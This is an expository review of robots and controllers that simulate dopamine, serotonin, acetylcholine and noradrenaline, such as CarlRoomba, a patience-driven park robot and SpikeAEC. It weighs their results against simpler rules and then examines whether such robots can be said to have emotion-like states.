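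This is much better evidence for opponency than Krichmar had in 2013, because the researchers changed both signals in the same animals. But they found opposition in learning about rewards, which CarlRoomba doesn't do. Serotonin could slow that learning without making an animal move towards a wall. Also, a reward reduced serotonin in the mice, while in CarlRoomba an interesting object excites dopamine and has no direct effect on serotonin. Adding an inhibitory connection from the object neuron to serotonin would make the robot more like the mice, and bolder when it met something new.

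The evidence linking serotonin to withdrawal is weaker. Boureau and Dayan report that punishment activates serotonin neurons and releases serotonin, but reward affects the raphe nuclei as well. Asher and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which many neurons in the dorsal raphe responded according to the size of an expected reward, and some tracked the animal's progress towards a delayed one. Animals will also work to receive electrical stimulation of the raphe. These nuclei contain several types of neuron, so such results don't all concern serotonin, but recordings from neurons identified as serotonergic haven't settled the question either. Different serotonin neurons may have different functions, which CarlRoomba's single serotonin neuron can't represent.

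Findings on persistence and movement also complicate the view that dopamine and serotonin are opponents. In a task with four options, people with depleted serotonin stuck more to their previous choices and responded less to reward, whereas the robot CarlRoomba became more exploratory when its serotonin was low. In the recordings of serotonin cells that Daw and colleagues examined in 2002, activity most clearly followed general motor arousal, which fits poorly with the idea that serotonin makes an animal withdraw.

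Dopamine's role in approach has the strongest support, but animals also appear to use dopamine when they act to escape danger. A robot that races back to its dock to escape a threat should therefore probably have a high level of simulated dopamine.

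## Robots built on patience, attention and movement

### Dopamine as readiness to move

Low dopamine keeps CarlRoomba near the walls, but the robot in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) could hardly reach a wall without dopamine. The robot, a Khepera with a gripper, performed a version of a task used with hungry rats, which at first keep to the edge of an open arena and later fetch food from the centre to eat in a corner. Small foil-covered cylinders represented the food, and lit corners represented the nest.

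Five routines competed for control: seek a wall, follow a wall, seek a cylinder, pick it up, and put it down. Each had a salience, a number for its current urgency, which depended on the sensors and two internal drives. "Fear" started high and fell with time in the arena. "Hunger" rose with time and fell when the robot put a cylinder down in a lit corner.

The saliences fed a model of the basal ganglia, the group of structures deep in the brain to which the striatum belongs. The basal ganglia constantly inhibit the motor systems, and they select an action by lifting that inhibition for it alone. In the striatum, neurons with D1 dopamine receptors help to lift the inhibition, and neurons with D2 receptors help to keep it in place. Tonic dopamine, written λ, sets how strongly each group responds to its input:

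D1 input weight = 1 + λ

D2 input weight = 1 − λ

The inhibition left on a routine then determines its gate, which runs from 0 (blocked) to 1 (fully released):

gate = 1 − inhibition / 0.169

The constant 0.169 is the inhibition when no routine has any salience. The program multiplies each routine's wheel and gripper commands by its gate and adds the results together. If the winning routine has a gate of 0.5, the robot carries out that routine at half speed. If a losing routine has a gate of 0.2, its commands are still added to the movement at a fifth of their strength.

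Prescott and colleagues ran five two-minute trials at each of 18 levels of λ, plus 26 more at levels where the results varied. A trial counted as a success if the robot found and followed a wall early on and later delivered a cylinder to a lit corner.

| Tonic dopamine (λ) | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| 0.03–0.06 | Moved too slowly to complete even the first task, and stood still for 38 seconds per trial at 0.03 |
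| 0.09–0.12 | Moved slowly, abandoned actions halfway and never succeeded |
| 0.15–0.18 | Succeeded in some trials |
| 0.20–0.28 | Succeeded in all 30 trials |
| 0.31–0.43 | Usually succeeded at the lower levels, but often failed to grasp the cylinder at 0.40 and 0.43 |
| 0.46 | Never succeeded |

The failures on either side of the peak are more informative than its position, because earlier work had already found that the model selected well at about 0.2. At 0.12, the robot left its gripper arm down in 80% of trials. Its sensors then detected the arm as an obstacle, and the robot circled slowly until time ran out.

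High dopamine made the robot switch often between routines. While it followed a wall, commands leaking from the cylinder-seeking routine pushed it slightly off course. When it lost sight of the wall, the salience of wall following fell sharply and another routine took over. To check this explanation, Prescott and colleagues ran 90 more trials with a filter that fully opened the winning routine's gate and shut all the others. Carrying a cylinder to the wall and returning takes at least seven bouts of behaviour. At λ of 0.40 and 0.43, successful runs took about 21 bouts without the filter and 9 with it.

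Without a robot, the same basal ganglia model had predicted more blending of two actions at high dopamine, but not this flitting. The unexpected flitting is a good example of what Krichmar hoped to gain from building a complete, behaving model, though a simulation with realistic wheels and walls might have revealed it too.

Hunger also changed how much dopamine the robot needed. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot found its first cylinder after an average of 67 seconds in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. The longer search gave hunger more time to build up and strengthen a weak selection. At 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed. The robot found its first cylinder after an average of 37 seconds in successful trials and 63 seconds in failed ones, because strong hunger made the leakage worse. Prescott and colleagues compare the low-dopamine case with Parkinson's disease, in which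 patients who struggle to start walking can sometimes move almost normally to escape a fire.

This robot raises two problems for the interpretation of CarlRoomba. First, its dopamine supports both wall seeking and foraging, which fits the evidence that animals use dopamine for active escape. Second, it has no simulated serotonin, yet in a run with λ fixed at 0.20 it went to the wall, followed it, and turned to the cylinders after about 50 seconds. Two drives that change over time were enough to produce the sequence Krichmar used as his standard, in which the robot goes to the walls first and then the centre.

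### Serotonin as patience

Krichmar's laboratory later used simulated serotonin to model patience rather than withdrawal. Miyazaki and colleagues, who had linked serotonin to waiting in rats, also found that stimulating serotonin neurons with light made mice more patient, especially when the timing of a reward was uncertain. *Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation* (Xing, Zou and Krichmar, 2019) used the model from that mouse experiment to decide how long a robot should look for a place before giving up.

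The robot had six wheels and a smartphone that supplied its camera, compass and GPS. It had to visit a series of waypoints in a park, spaced 50–60 metres apart, and a waypoint counted as reached when the phone's position was within 20 metres of it. During a search, the program compared a random number with the current probability of waiting, which fell over time. If the number was higher, the robot skipped ahead to a randomly chosen later waypoint, which it then had to reach. It could never skip the final waypoint.

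In the model, serotonin makes an animal overestimate the chance that a reward is coming. Xing and colleagues set this initial estimate to 0.50 for low serotonin and 0.95 for high. They assumed that reaching a waypoint takes 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the waypoint is still within reach after a fruitless search:

| Seconds of searching | Low serotonin | High serotonin |
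|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 40 | 33% | 90% |
| 68 | 7% | 61% |
| 97 | 0.2% | 4% |

Xing and colleagues' printed equation would make the high-serotonin robot give up sooner, but their plotted curves and the robot's behaviour match the table. In six trials at each serotonin level in a flat park, the robot skipped nine waypoints with low serotonin and two with high. Before skipping one, it searched for an average of 68 seconds with low serotonin and 97 with high.

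More patience did not help when the robot had no way to find its target. Tall buildings around a sunken park on the university campus made GPS unreliable. In all four high-serotonin trials there, the robot gave up on a waypoint after around 98 seconds. In one further trial, it used a network that had learned from camera images to keep to the pavement. It reached every waypoint in 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with an average of 6 minutes 1 second for the runs with shortcuts.

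Xing and colleagues did not compare the robot with one that had a plain time limit, and beating a benchmark was not their aim. Limits of 68 and 97 seconds would probably have produced much the same trips. The biological model would be more useful if the robot changed its own serotonin level during a journey. The researchers set the level by hand in these trials, but they suggest linking it to the battery or to the importance of a goal.

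As in Doya's scheme, more serotonin makes the robot wait longer, but it does so by making the reward seem more likely to exist rather than by making a distant reward worth more. This more naturally explains why stimulation mattered most when the timing was uncertain, since a mouse that knows exactly when food is due has little room to overestimate the chance that it will come.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

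A robot may fail to find its waypoint because its GPS reading is inaccurate or because the waypoint is no longer accessible. Yu and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses different chemicals to signal these two kinds of uncertainty. In their account, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, a surprise large enough to suggest that the situation has changed.

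Yu and Dayan made the threshold for surprise depend on expected uncertainty, so that an animal tolerates more failures from a cue it already knows to be unreliable. For example, if a weather forecast is right 70% of the time, one wrong forecast is no reason to stop using it, but ten in a row suggest that something has changed. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, two or three failures would be enough to suggest a change.

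In Aston-Jones and Cohen's adaptive gain theory, from the same year, noradrenaline instead shifts an animal between exploiting a task and exploring. It does this by increasing gain, the g in CarlRoomba's first equation, across the brain. A phasic burst increases gain briefly, just as the animal reaches a decision about its task, so the response to that decision is strong. A high tonic level increases gain all the time, so the animal also responds strongly to distractions. Frontal areas that monitor a task's drawbacks and rewards make the gain adaptive by shifting the animal towards the tonic mode when the task is no longer worthwhile.

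Krichmar and Hwu describe CARL as an example of this trade-off, but CARL's bursts came from simulated dopamine and serotonin, whereas Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory was about noradrenaline.

The two theories can also give noradrenaline opposite effects. In Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory, a burst helps the animal carry on with its task, whereas in robots based on Yu and Dayan's theory, a burst makes the controller abandon what it was doing. The conflict may be partly due to different timescales, because a real burst lasts a fraction of a second, while simulated surprise can build up over many attempts.

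### A robot that guesses what someone wants

Avery, Nitz, Krichmar and colleagues (2012) simulated acetylcholine and noradrenaline together in *Simulation of cholinergic and noradrenergic modulation of behavior in uncertain environments*. A later system from Krichmar's laboratory used the two simulated chemicals to guess an unstated goal. Zou (2021) describes that system in full in *Neurorobotic Investigation of Biologically Plausible Neural Networks*.

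In the main test, the program was given two noisy handwritten digits side by side and had to report the correct one without being told the rule. The rule could be to pick the even digit, the odd one, the low one (0 to 4) or the high one (5 to 9). Each main rule lasted for about 400 trials, then changed without warning. It applied in 99%, 85% or 70% of those trials, and its opposite (such as "odd" instead of "even") applied in the rest.

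Once the program had guessed a goal, it used contrastive excitation backprop to direct its attention. This method works backwards through a trained image network to find the pixels that support the chosen goal, and subtracts those that support other goals. The network then identifies the digit that stands out. Given the right goal, it identified the right digit in 87–95% of cases, depending on the goal.

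Four acetylcholine neurons, one for each goal, and a single noradrenaline neuron handled the guessing. The chance of picking a goal was proportional to e^(0.7 × ACh), where ACh is the activity of that goal's neuron. Doya's scheme uses the same choice rule, but lets noradrenaline set the multiplier, which Zou fixed at 0.7. Each result then changed two of the neurons:

| Result | Acetylcholine neuron for the guessed goal | Noradrenaline neuron |
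|---|---|---|
| Correct | × 1.40, up to 10 | × 0.70, down to 0.25 |
| Wrong | × 0.90 | × 1.10, up to 1 |

When noradrenaline exceeded m / (0.5 + m), where m is the average of the four acetylcholine neurons, all five neurons went back to their starting values.

At the start, the acetylcholine neurons are all at 1 and each goal has a 25% chance of being picked. Seven correct guesses raise one neuron to its maximum of 10, and the program then picks that goal more than 99% of the time. If the main goal changes, it takes about a dozen wrong guesses in a row for noradrenaline to cross the threshold and erase what the program has learned. A correct guess cancels nearly four wrong ones, so scattered wrong guesses rarely cause a reset.

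Zou says that the acetylcholine neurons track expected uncertainty, but their activity rises as a goal proves reliable, so it is closer to a measure of confidence. This reverses the threshold in Yu and Dayan's model, so that tolerance for failure increases when a goal is reliable rather than when a cue is unreliable.

Zou compared the full system with versions that had neurons removed and with two simpler ways of choosing a goal. The reliability of the main goal varied in these runs.

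| Version | Trials correct on the main goal | Trials needed to adapt to a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% | 30 |
| Without noradrenaline | 70.8% | 54 |
| Without acetylcholine | 19.8% | 400 |
| Always picks the goal with the most acetylcholine | 76.4% | 24 |
| Keeps a goal after a success and guesses at random after a failure | 63.1% | 23 |

A program that was always given the main goal would score about 78%, based on how often that goal applied and how often the network misread a digit, so the full system had little room to improve. Removing acetylcholine was certain to ruin performance, because nothing else in the program keeps track of which goal has been working. Removing noradrenaline is a better test. It nearly doubled the time needed to adapt but lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

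The last row of the table shows the only baseline without simulated neuromodulators. It adapted fastest but abandoned a good goal after every failure. A running average of each goal's success rate would have been a stronger baseline and just as easy to program.

Performance also depended heavily on the numbers the designers chose. *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains* (Zou, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier version with much gentler multipliers, such as 1.04 for a correct guess instead of 1.40. That version was right on the main goal in only 49.5% of trials. Both accounts report that a wide range of values gave stable results, but the earlier version's low score suggests that stable results weren't always good ones.

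For the robot test, Zou used a Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, in a classroom. The robot had to guess whether a user wanted to eat, work on a computer, read or greet someone. It took pictures from three angles, directed attention to an object that suited its guess, and fetched the object or pointed at it. If it guessed "eat", it might bring an apple. The user answered yes or no, and that answer updated the neurons.

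The desired action changed every 50 trials, and across five runs the robot guessed it wrongly 23.8% of the time. The robot took 13 trials on average to adapt, or 26% of each block, so it probably made most of the wrong guesses while it was searching for the new action. It made more errors in recognising the object, with an error rate of 30.6%. The action was fully reliable between changes, so this test didn't require the robot to tell an unreliable goal from a new one. Zou did not repeat the removals or the comparison with simpler rules on the robot.

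CarlRoomba uses acetylcholine and noradrenaline together as a single filter for repeated events, which alone could not teach a robot what its user wanted. In Zou's system, acetylcholine builds up a preference and noradrenaline erases it.

### Acetylcholine as a call to explore

*SpikeAEC* also uses acetylcholine to handle uncertainty. More acetylcholine makes its robot more likely to try something else, whereas it makes Zou's program more likely to stay with a goal.

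The controller has four parts. An Actor, modelled on the basal ganglia, proposes the best action it has learned. An Explorer proposes an alternative only when recent results have been poor. A Critic calculates the temporal-difference error, and an Arbitrator uses that error to choose between the two proposals. The Arbitrator is a simulated group of tonically active neurons, cells in the striatum that release acetylcholine.

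These neurons burst when their activity passes a threshold, T, which changes after each action:

T(next) = T + 0.0015 × error

A result that is worse than expected lowers the threshold and makes a burst more likely. The burst releases acetylcholine, and the pause that follows it lets dopamine through. The program adds up the balance between the two over a short period, M, and calculates the chance of exploring:

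P(explore) = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.5 × M − 2.4))

When neither chemical dominates, M is 0 and the chance is about 8%. If acetylcholine raises M to 0.5, the chance is 86%. The same signals control learning. Dopamine changes the Actor's connections, and acetylcholine changes the Explorer's.

Its designers tested the controller on a simulated Pioneer robot, which had to reach a target among fixed and moving obstacles. They also tested versions with simpler parts. With a fixed chance of exploring in place of the Arbitrator, the robot took 57 rounds of training to settle on a route, compared with 45 for the full controller, and its later trips took 42 seconds instead of 35. With ordinary random exploration in place of both the Arbitrator and the Explorer, it needed 63 rounds. Because the simpler versions had the same body, task and Actor, these comparisons suggest that adjusting exploration to recent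 results helped, though the same adjustment could be made without modelling acetylcholine.

The headline gains over other brain-inspired controllers are less impressive than they look, because each uses a different rival:

| Measure | Reported gain | Gain over the best rival on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed | 24% | 6% |
| Length of route | 18% | 6% |
| Total reward | 5% | 5% |

*SpikeAEC* was still ahead on all three, but the methods it was compared with did not include a standard route planner. The designers also compare the robot's circling without acetylcholine to circling in mice with blocked acetylcholine receptors. They haven't yet run the controller on a physical robot, and plan to move it to specialised chips first. They also want to add serotonin for decisions about risk.

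### Three adjustable gains on a finished policy

All the learning in *SpikeAEC* changes connections. A demonstration by Amazon at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning took the opposite approach. Ruan, Fumarola and Torres, in *Knobs of the Mind*, trained a policy (a network that turns observations into actions) by reinforcement learning and then froze it. They changed its behaviour with three numbers:

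- A dopamine-like gain strengthened or weakened the pursuit of reward.
- A gain named after the 5-HT2 family of serotonin receptors widened or narrowed the range of actions.
- A penalty named after the 5-HT1 family made the agent more cautious when danger rose.

They used one policy in grid mazes, in computer-generated dungeons and on a four-legged robot. Because the weights never change, the policy can't learn new skills or forget old ones, and an operator can undo any adjustment at once. The abstract gives no scores or comparison with an unadjusted policy, so it is unclear how much the three numbers helped.

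Splitting serotonin by receptor is a sensible way to address a weakness of CarlRoomba, whose single serotonin neuron can shift behavior in only one direction. The receptor labels are still doubtful, because the cautious mice that Krichmar compared with CarlRoomba lacked a receptor of the 5-HT1 family, and a parameter named after that family that increases caution does not obviously match them.

### What the names contribute

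Only two of these five controllers outperformed a version that lacked neuromodulators or replaced them with a simpler rule, and neither did so on a physical robot.

| Controller | Does the neuromodulated part learn? | Physical robot? | Result against a simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | No, serotonin set by hand | Yes, outdoors | Not tested |
| Zou | Yes, from yes-or-no answers | Yes, in a classroom | More accurate but slower to adapt, on digits only |
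| Prescott and colleagues | No | Yes, on a table-top | At high dopamine, a filter that let only the winner act reduced switching |
| *SpikeAEC* | Yes, from reward | No | Faster training and shorter trips than with a fixed chance of exploring |
| Ruan and colleagues | No, policy frozen | Yes, four-legged | None reported |

Engineers mostly don't need the names of the neuromodulators. Xing and colleagues could rename serotonin "patience" without changing any of their robot's trips. Prescott and colleagues would lose more by dropping the name dopamine, because in their model it has to act on two kinds of receptor in opposite ways, and experiments with dopamine drugs could show that the model is wrong. They are also the only one of the five groups whose main aim was to explain animals and patients.

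Dopamine has the most consistent role. In the Actor in *SpikeAEC*, it strengthens the pathway that releases an action and weakens the one that blocks it, much as it does in the work of Prescott and colleagues. Short bursts of dopamine also drive learning there, and the two roles are compatible because the brain appears to use dopamine for both. CarlRoomba is the exception, since its dopamine favours two particular behaviours.

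The roles of acetylcholine and serotonin are harder to reconcile across robots. A brain could use the same chemical for different purposes in different regions, or through different receptors, but a controller with one global level of each chemical can't. If one robot combined the controllers of CarlRoomba and the park robot, with a single serotonin level for both, a flash of light would send it back to its dock and also make it search longer for a lost waypoint.

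## Whether these robots have emotion-like states

Krichmar's words for CarlRoomba, "anxious" and "curious", describe what the robot does. An argument for reading more into them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In animals, emotions are at least partly shifts in how the whole brain works, and neuromodulators produce those shifts.
2. Robots such as CarlRoomba undergo functionally similar shifts.
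3. Therefore these robots have emotion-like states, which do some of the work an emotion does in an animal, whether or not the robot feels anything.

The conclusion leaves open whether the robots feel anything. The argument's weak point is the phrase "at least partly", because having one part of an emotion may not be enough for an emotion-like state. A fever is partly a rise in temperature, but a bath that warms up doesn't have a fever. The argument needs an account of what else an emotion involves, and a reason to think that the robots share enough of it.

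### Emotion as a pattern of neuromodulation

The premise about animals comes closest to the proposal in Fellous's *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion* (1999) that an emotional state is the pattern of neuromodulation across many brain structures at a given moment. The pattern includes both which chemicals are acting and where they act. In this account, the effect of neuromodulation depends on what each structure does, so it changes learning and recall in a memory structure and the reflex itself in a reflex pathway. Fellous rejected the idea that a few specialised brain centres produce emotion, as well as the idea that chemicals produce it by acting diffusely on the whole brain.

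Some of his best evidence concerns the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps animals respond to danger. In the experiments he reviews, rats learned to avoid an action that had led to something unpleasant. When researchers then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor, the rats remembered this less well, and the effect depended on the dose. Injecting noradrenaline at the same time reversed the effect. In rabbits, opiates in one part of the amygdala impaired the learning of a conditioned change in heart rate, and naloxone, which blocks opiates, reversed the impairment.

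These experiments are good evidence that neuromodulators affect how strongly an unpleasant event changes later behaviour, but weaker evidence that the pattern of neuromodulation is the emotion. Fellous admitted that he had not shown that such patterns usefully characterise emotional states, and that they might be too variable to do so. He also accepted that some modulation of brain centres has nothing to do with emotion, such as when the sight of water increases thirst. So even if every emotion is a pattern of neuromodulation, a robot with simulated neuromodulators need not have anything like an emotion.

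Fellous's account also requires more than CarlRoomba has. The robot has one serotonin level and one dopamine level, and both affect only the choice between four routines. The wall-following demo runs the same way whatever the serotonin level. Fellous put fixed responses of this sort, such as the knee jerk, at the bottom of a scale that runs through drives and instincts to cognition. He thought reflex circuits undergo so little neuromodulation that experimenters can treat reflexes as independent of emotion.

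CarlRoomba's serotonin is barely a neuromodulator in the strict sense, because the serotonin neuron doesn't change how other neurons respond or learn. It adds a large input to the two "anxious" state neurons, as any excitatory neuron could, and this input specifically favours withdrawal. In CarlRoomba, only the acetylcholine/noradrenaline filter changes how strongly other signals affect the robot. The dopamine in Prescott and colleagues' robot is a better example of neuromodulation, because it changes the weight of the inputs to the model striatum.

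In *Emotions* (2004), Arbib and Fellous asked what it would mean for a robot to have an emotion, and distinguished emotional expression, which helps a robot communicate with people, from emotion as a mechanism that organises behaviour. CarlRoomba has no face or voice, so the case for its having emotion-like states depends entirely on how its internal state organises its behaviour. Arbib and Fellous also noted that animal chemistry differs greatly from the workings of machines. CarlRoomba's serotonin is only simulated on a netbook, so any similarity to animal emotion has to lie in what the robot's internal state does.

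In the conference paper *From human emotions to robot emotions* (2004), Fellous suggested that one of the main functions of emotion is to communicate simplified but high-impact information at many levels. CarlRoomba's tonic serotonin partly fits this description. It doesn't record whether a light or a series of bumps raised it, but it makes the robot more likely to withdraw from whatever comes next. The information is simple and has a high impact, but it doesn't reach many levels.

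### Survival circuits instead of emotions

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on the amygdala and threat, would describe the robot without emotion words. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he proposed that researchers look for survival circuits in animals. These circuits detect challenges and opportunities and organise the animal's response. They include at least the circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He argued that they contribute to feelings only indirectly and that producing feelings is not their function.

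Survival circuits don't match the everyday list of emotions. LeDoux doesn't propose a circuit for anger, for example, because animals attack for different reasons. He assigns attacks in self-protection to defence, attacks on rivals for a mate to reproduction, and attacks on prey to feeding.

In LeDoux's terms, CarlRoomba has a crude defence circuit with an innate trigger: light acts through serotonin to send the robot to the wall, and LeDoux lists bright open spaces among the innate threats to rodents. In an animal, an active survival circuit prioritises some responses and inhibits others. It also arouses the brain and body, directs attention to relevant events, and starts learning. CarlRoomba's serotonin prioritises some responses and inhibits some of the others, but it does not affect the attentional filter or learning.

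Much of the disagreement between Fellous and LeDoux is about words. Both think that animals have internal mechanisms that reorganise behaviour when something important happens. LeDoux uses words such as "fear" only for what people consciously feel. In his usage, a neuromodulatory shift is at most an ingredient of an emotion, so the first premise is false as worded. But someone who accepts his usage can still claim that the robot has a simple defensive state, and almost all of the argument would apply to that claim.

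The suffix in "emotion-like" is a compromise borrowed from animal research. According to the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, researchers use terms such as "anxiety-like" and "fear-like" to signal that they take no position on whether or how the animal experiences the state. A rat's state resembles a person's in its chemistry, its anatomy and its many effects on the body, so the main question is whether and how the rat experiences it. With a robot, it is also unclear whether the state itself resembles a person's.

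### Four marks of an emotion state

A test of that resemblance should not depend on species or feelings. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) offer one designed for animals as distant from humans as flies and worms. They treat an emotion as a central nervous system state triggered by particular stimuli. The state causes behaviour, bodily changes and, in humans, feelings, but these effects are not part of it. They propose scalability, valence, persistence and generalisation as four general features of emotions.

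Scalability means that the state comes in degrees. A more intense state can produce stronger behaviour or a different kind of behaviour. For example, an octopus that relies on camouflage when a threat is far away will squirt ink and jet off when the threat gets close. In CarlRoomba, the obvious candidate for a scalable state is the tonic level of serotonin, which can rise by different amounts above its resting value of 1. The robot's behaviour is less scalable than its serotonin level. Its light neuron is either on or off, so it responds identically to a blinding light and one just above the threshold. Serotonin also supports both "anxious" routines equally, so a higher level does not switch the robot from one kind of withdrawal to another.

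The equations allow some scaling, mostly in how long the state lasts. Suppose the light is on and tonic serotonin is 2.1, as it might be at the end of the flash. Ignoring feedback from the state neurons, the serotonin neuron's activity is 0.96. Increasing the tonic level to 4 raises the activity only to 0.999, because it can't exceed 1. But with the standard time constant, if no events occur, the tonic level takes about two minutes to fall to 1.1 from 2.1, and nearly three from 4. A more "frightened" CarlRoomba would behave almost the same at the time but stay wary for longer.

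For valence, Anderson and Adolphs draw on Charles Darwin's principle that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviour. The simplest pair is approach and withdrawal. CarlRoomba's simulated dopamine and serotonin have opposed effects of this kind.

But two states can produce opposite behaviour without one being positive and the other negative. Anderson and Adolphs mention that fear widens the eyes and nostrils while disgust narrows them, though both are unpleasant. In CarlRoomba, nothing beyond the opposed behaviour makes high serotonin bad for the robot. It learns nothing about places, so it would not learn to avoid those where its serotonin had risen. Its states count as positive or negative because Krichmar chose to treat light as a threat and objects as potentially rewarding.

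Of the marks of an emotion-like state, CarlRoomba shows persistence most clearly. Flies that receive repeated puffs of air remain unusually active afterwards, and dopamine controls how long this lasts. In the robot, the time constant of the tonic level controls how long the effects of an event last, and those of a ten-second flash can last more than a minute. A long stretch of wall following is not enough to show persistence, because the tonic level is apparent in the robot's behavior only when a new event forces a choice.

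Such a choice also tests for generalisation, in which a state caused by one event affects the response to another. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell, as if it predicted something bad. For CarlRoomba, a bump is ambiguous because it excites both dopamine and serotonin. Soon after the flash, a bump favours withdrawal, but after the robot has had an object in view for a few seconds, it favours exploration. The comparison with the bees is closer than the one with mice in the open field, because it concerns how a past event changes the effect of a present one. In the robot, though, the ambiguity is built in through two connections of equal weight.

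Anderson and Adolphs add that many different stimuli can cause an emotion state and that the state then has many effects. CarlRoomba meets the first condition to a small extent, since both light and bumps raise its serotonin. It meets the second less well, because its tonic serotonin level changes which of four routines will run, while a fear state in a mammal changes behaviour, stress hormones, heart rate, blood pressure, attention and memory.

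This matters because their "acid test" for a central state is that disturbing it should change several outputs together. Their example is the fruit fly's daily clock. A mutation in the clock's machinery alters many daily rhythms, while a mutation in one output alters only that rhythm. When Krichmar lengthened serotonin's time constant, "anxious" behaviour increased and "curious" behaviour decreased. But the robot runs only one routine at a time, so more of one kind of behaviour has to mean less of the other, and the two changes count as a change in one output.

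Prescott and colleagues' robot does better on this point. Changing its dopamine parameter affected how fast it moved, whether it completed actions and how often it switched between them. But the researchers set that parameter by hand and no event in the arena could change it, so the robot does not meet the more basic requirement that stimuli trigger the state.

### A thermostat with a slow memory

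A much simpler machine can also meet the four marks. Imagine a thermostat that controls a heater and a cooler. Once a minute it updates a memory, M, of how cold the room has been:

M(t) = M(t − 1) + (C(t) − M(t − 1)) / 50

C is how many degrees the room is below its target, and it is negative when the room is too warm. A positive M turns on the heater and a negative M turns on the cooler, with power proportional to M. When a sensor on the door detects that it has opened, the thermostat doubles its current output for a minute.

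Suppose M starts at 0 and a window stays open for half an hour, keeping the room 10 degrees too cold. M rises to 4.5. If somebody then closes the window and the room returns to its target temperature and stays there, half an hour later M will still be 2.5 and the heater will still be on. Opening the door then brings extra heat, whereas after a hot spell it would have brought extra cooling.

| Mark | CarlRoomba | Thermostat |
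|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Tonic serotonin can take many values | M is larger after a colder spell |
| Valence | Serotonin favours withdrawal, dopamine favours exploration | Positive M heats, negative M cools |
| Persistence | Tonic levels return to 1 with a time constant of 50 | M returns to 0 with a time constant of 50 |
| Generalisation | A flash changes the response to a later bump | A cold spell changes the response to an opened door |

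A thermostat that kept heating a room that was already warm enough would work poorly, but few people would call it anxious about the cold. Someone who thinks the marks are sufficient for an emotion-like state could accept that the thermostat has one, but then the term would no longer be very informative about CarlRoomba.

The better response is that Anderson and Adolphs offered the marks as a starting point for research on animals. Flies weren't designed to meet them, and researchers don't know in advance what internal states a fly has. If a fly's behaviour is scalable and persistent and carries over to new situations, researchers have a reason to look for a hidden state, which they can then manipulate. A robot's designer has already described its states in the program, so the marks can't reveal them, and the designer can add any of the marks with a line of code. Krichmar didn't build CarlRoomba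 to meet these criteria, which appeared a year after his paper, but he did add the tonic levels to give the robot a lasting context for its decisions, which is much the same as persistence and generalisation.

Anderson and Adolphs argued that a machine can reproduce emotional behaviour without having a central emotion state, and that such a machine has no emotion by their definition. They also thought engineers might one day build approximations of these states, once researchers understood how brains encode them.

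The answer also depends on the definition of emotion. In *Animal emotion*, Paul and Mendl (2018) distinguish descriptive definitions, which record how people use a word, from prescriptive ones, which specify what a scientist intends to study. They treat the four marks as one prescriptive definition among several. Edmund Rolls gives another, defining emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. CarlRoomba doesn't meet this definition at all because it can't learn to work for anything. Darwin X comes much closer because it learned to steer towards a hidden platform when reaching it brought a reward.

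Paul and Mendl don't rank these definitions, because they think each identifies a layer of human emotion that other species may have to different degrees. The same approach suits the robots, since CarlRoomba has the layer of lasting bias and Darwin X has the layer of learning from reward. The thermostat also has a lasting bias, but CarlRoomba's is richer, mainly because the robot responds to more events and chooses among more actions. Under the generous definition in the argument's conclusion, CarlRoomba has an emotion-like state, though a simple one.

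The simulated chemistry contributed little to that result. The thermostat has no neuromodulators. The robot's best claim to an emotion-like state rests on a slowly changing number that affects its response to several kinds of event, and an engineer could have given that number a name unrelated to brain chemistry.

### What the chemical names add

If a programmer replaced every "dopamine" with "A" and every "serotonin" with "B" in CarlRoomba's Matlab file, the robot would still head for the wall after the flash. The program would contain two numbers that rise after certain events and then fade. Each makes a different pair of routines more likely, and B also suppresses A. Someone who read only this version might recognise a scheme for setting priorities, but would have no reason to think of anxiety.

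The computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended a test of this kind in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He criticized "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND when understanding is what the programmer hopes to achieve. He advised renaming it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something. CarlRoomba's "anxious" states would have trouble with this test, because without the label they are demonstrations of wall following and docking.

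A chemical name can mean little even when the mechanism it labels affects what a network does. In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used simulated evolution to find one small network that could compute five logical functions, including AND and OR. Four numbers, named after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, adjust the network for each function. The first three are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10 for AND, and all three are 0.50 for OR. Setting "acetylcholine" to 0 reverses the network's answer, which turns AND into NAND.

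Claret and colleagues write that labels such as "serotonin" "carry no physiological meaning", so readers are unlikely to take a serotonin value of 0.90 as a sign that the network feels something. The values were still essential to the network's performance. When each function had its own values and the neurons had a suitable response curve, evolution found in each of 30 runs a network that mastered all five functions, but it never found one when all the functions shared the same values.

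*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for language-model agents, and one of the system's components is called NeuromodulatorEngine. When Bering tested what each component contributes, he replaced the engine's working code with a stand-in that used simulated values. The tests therefore can't show what the real component does, let alone whether its name is accurate.

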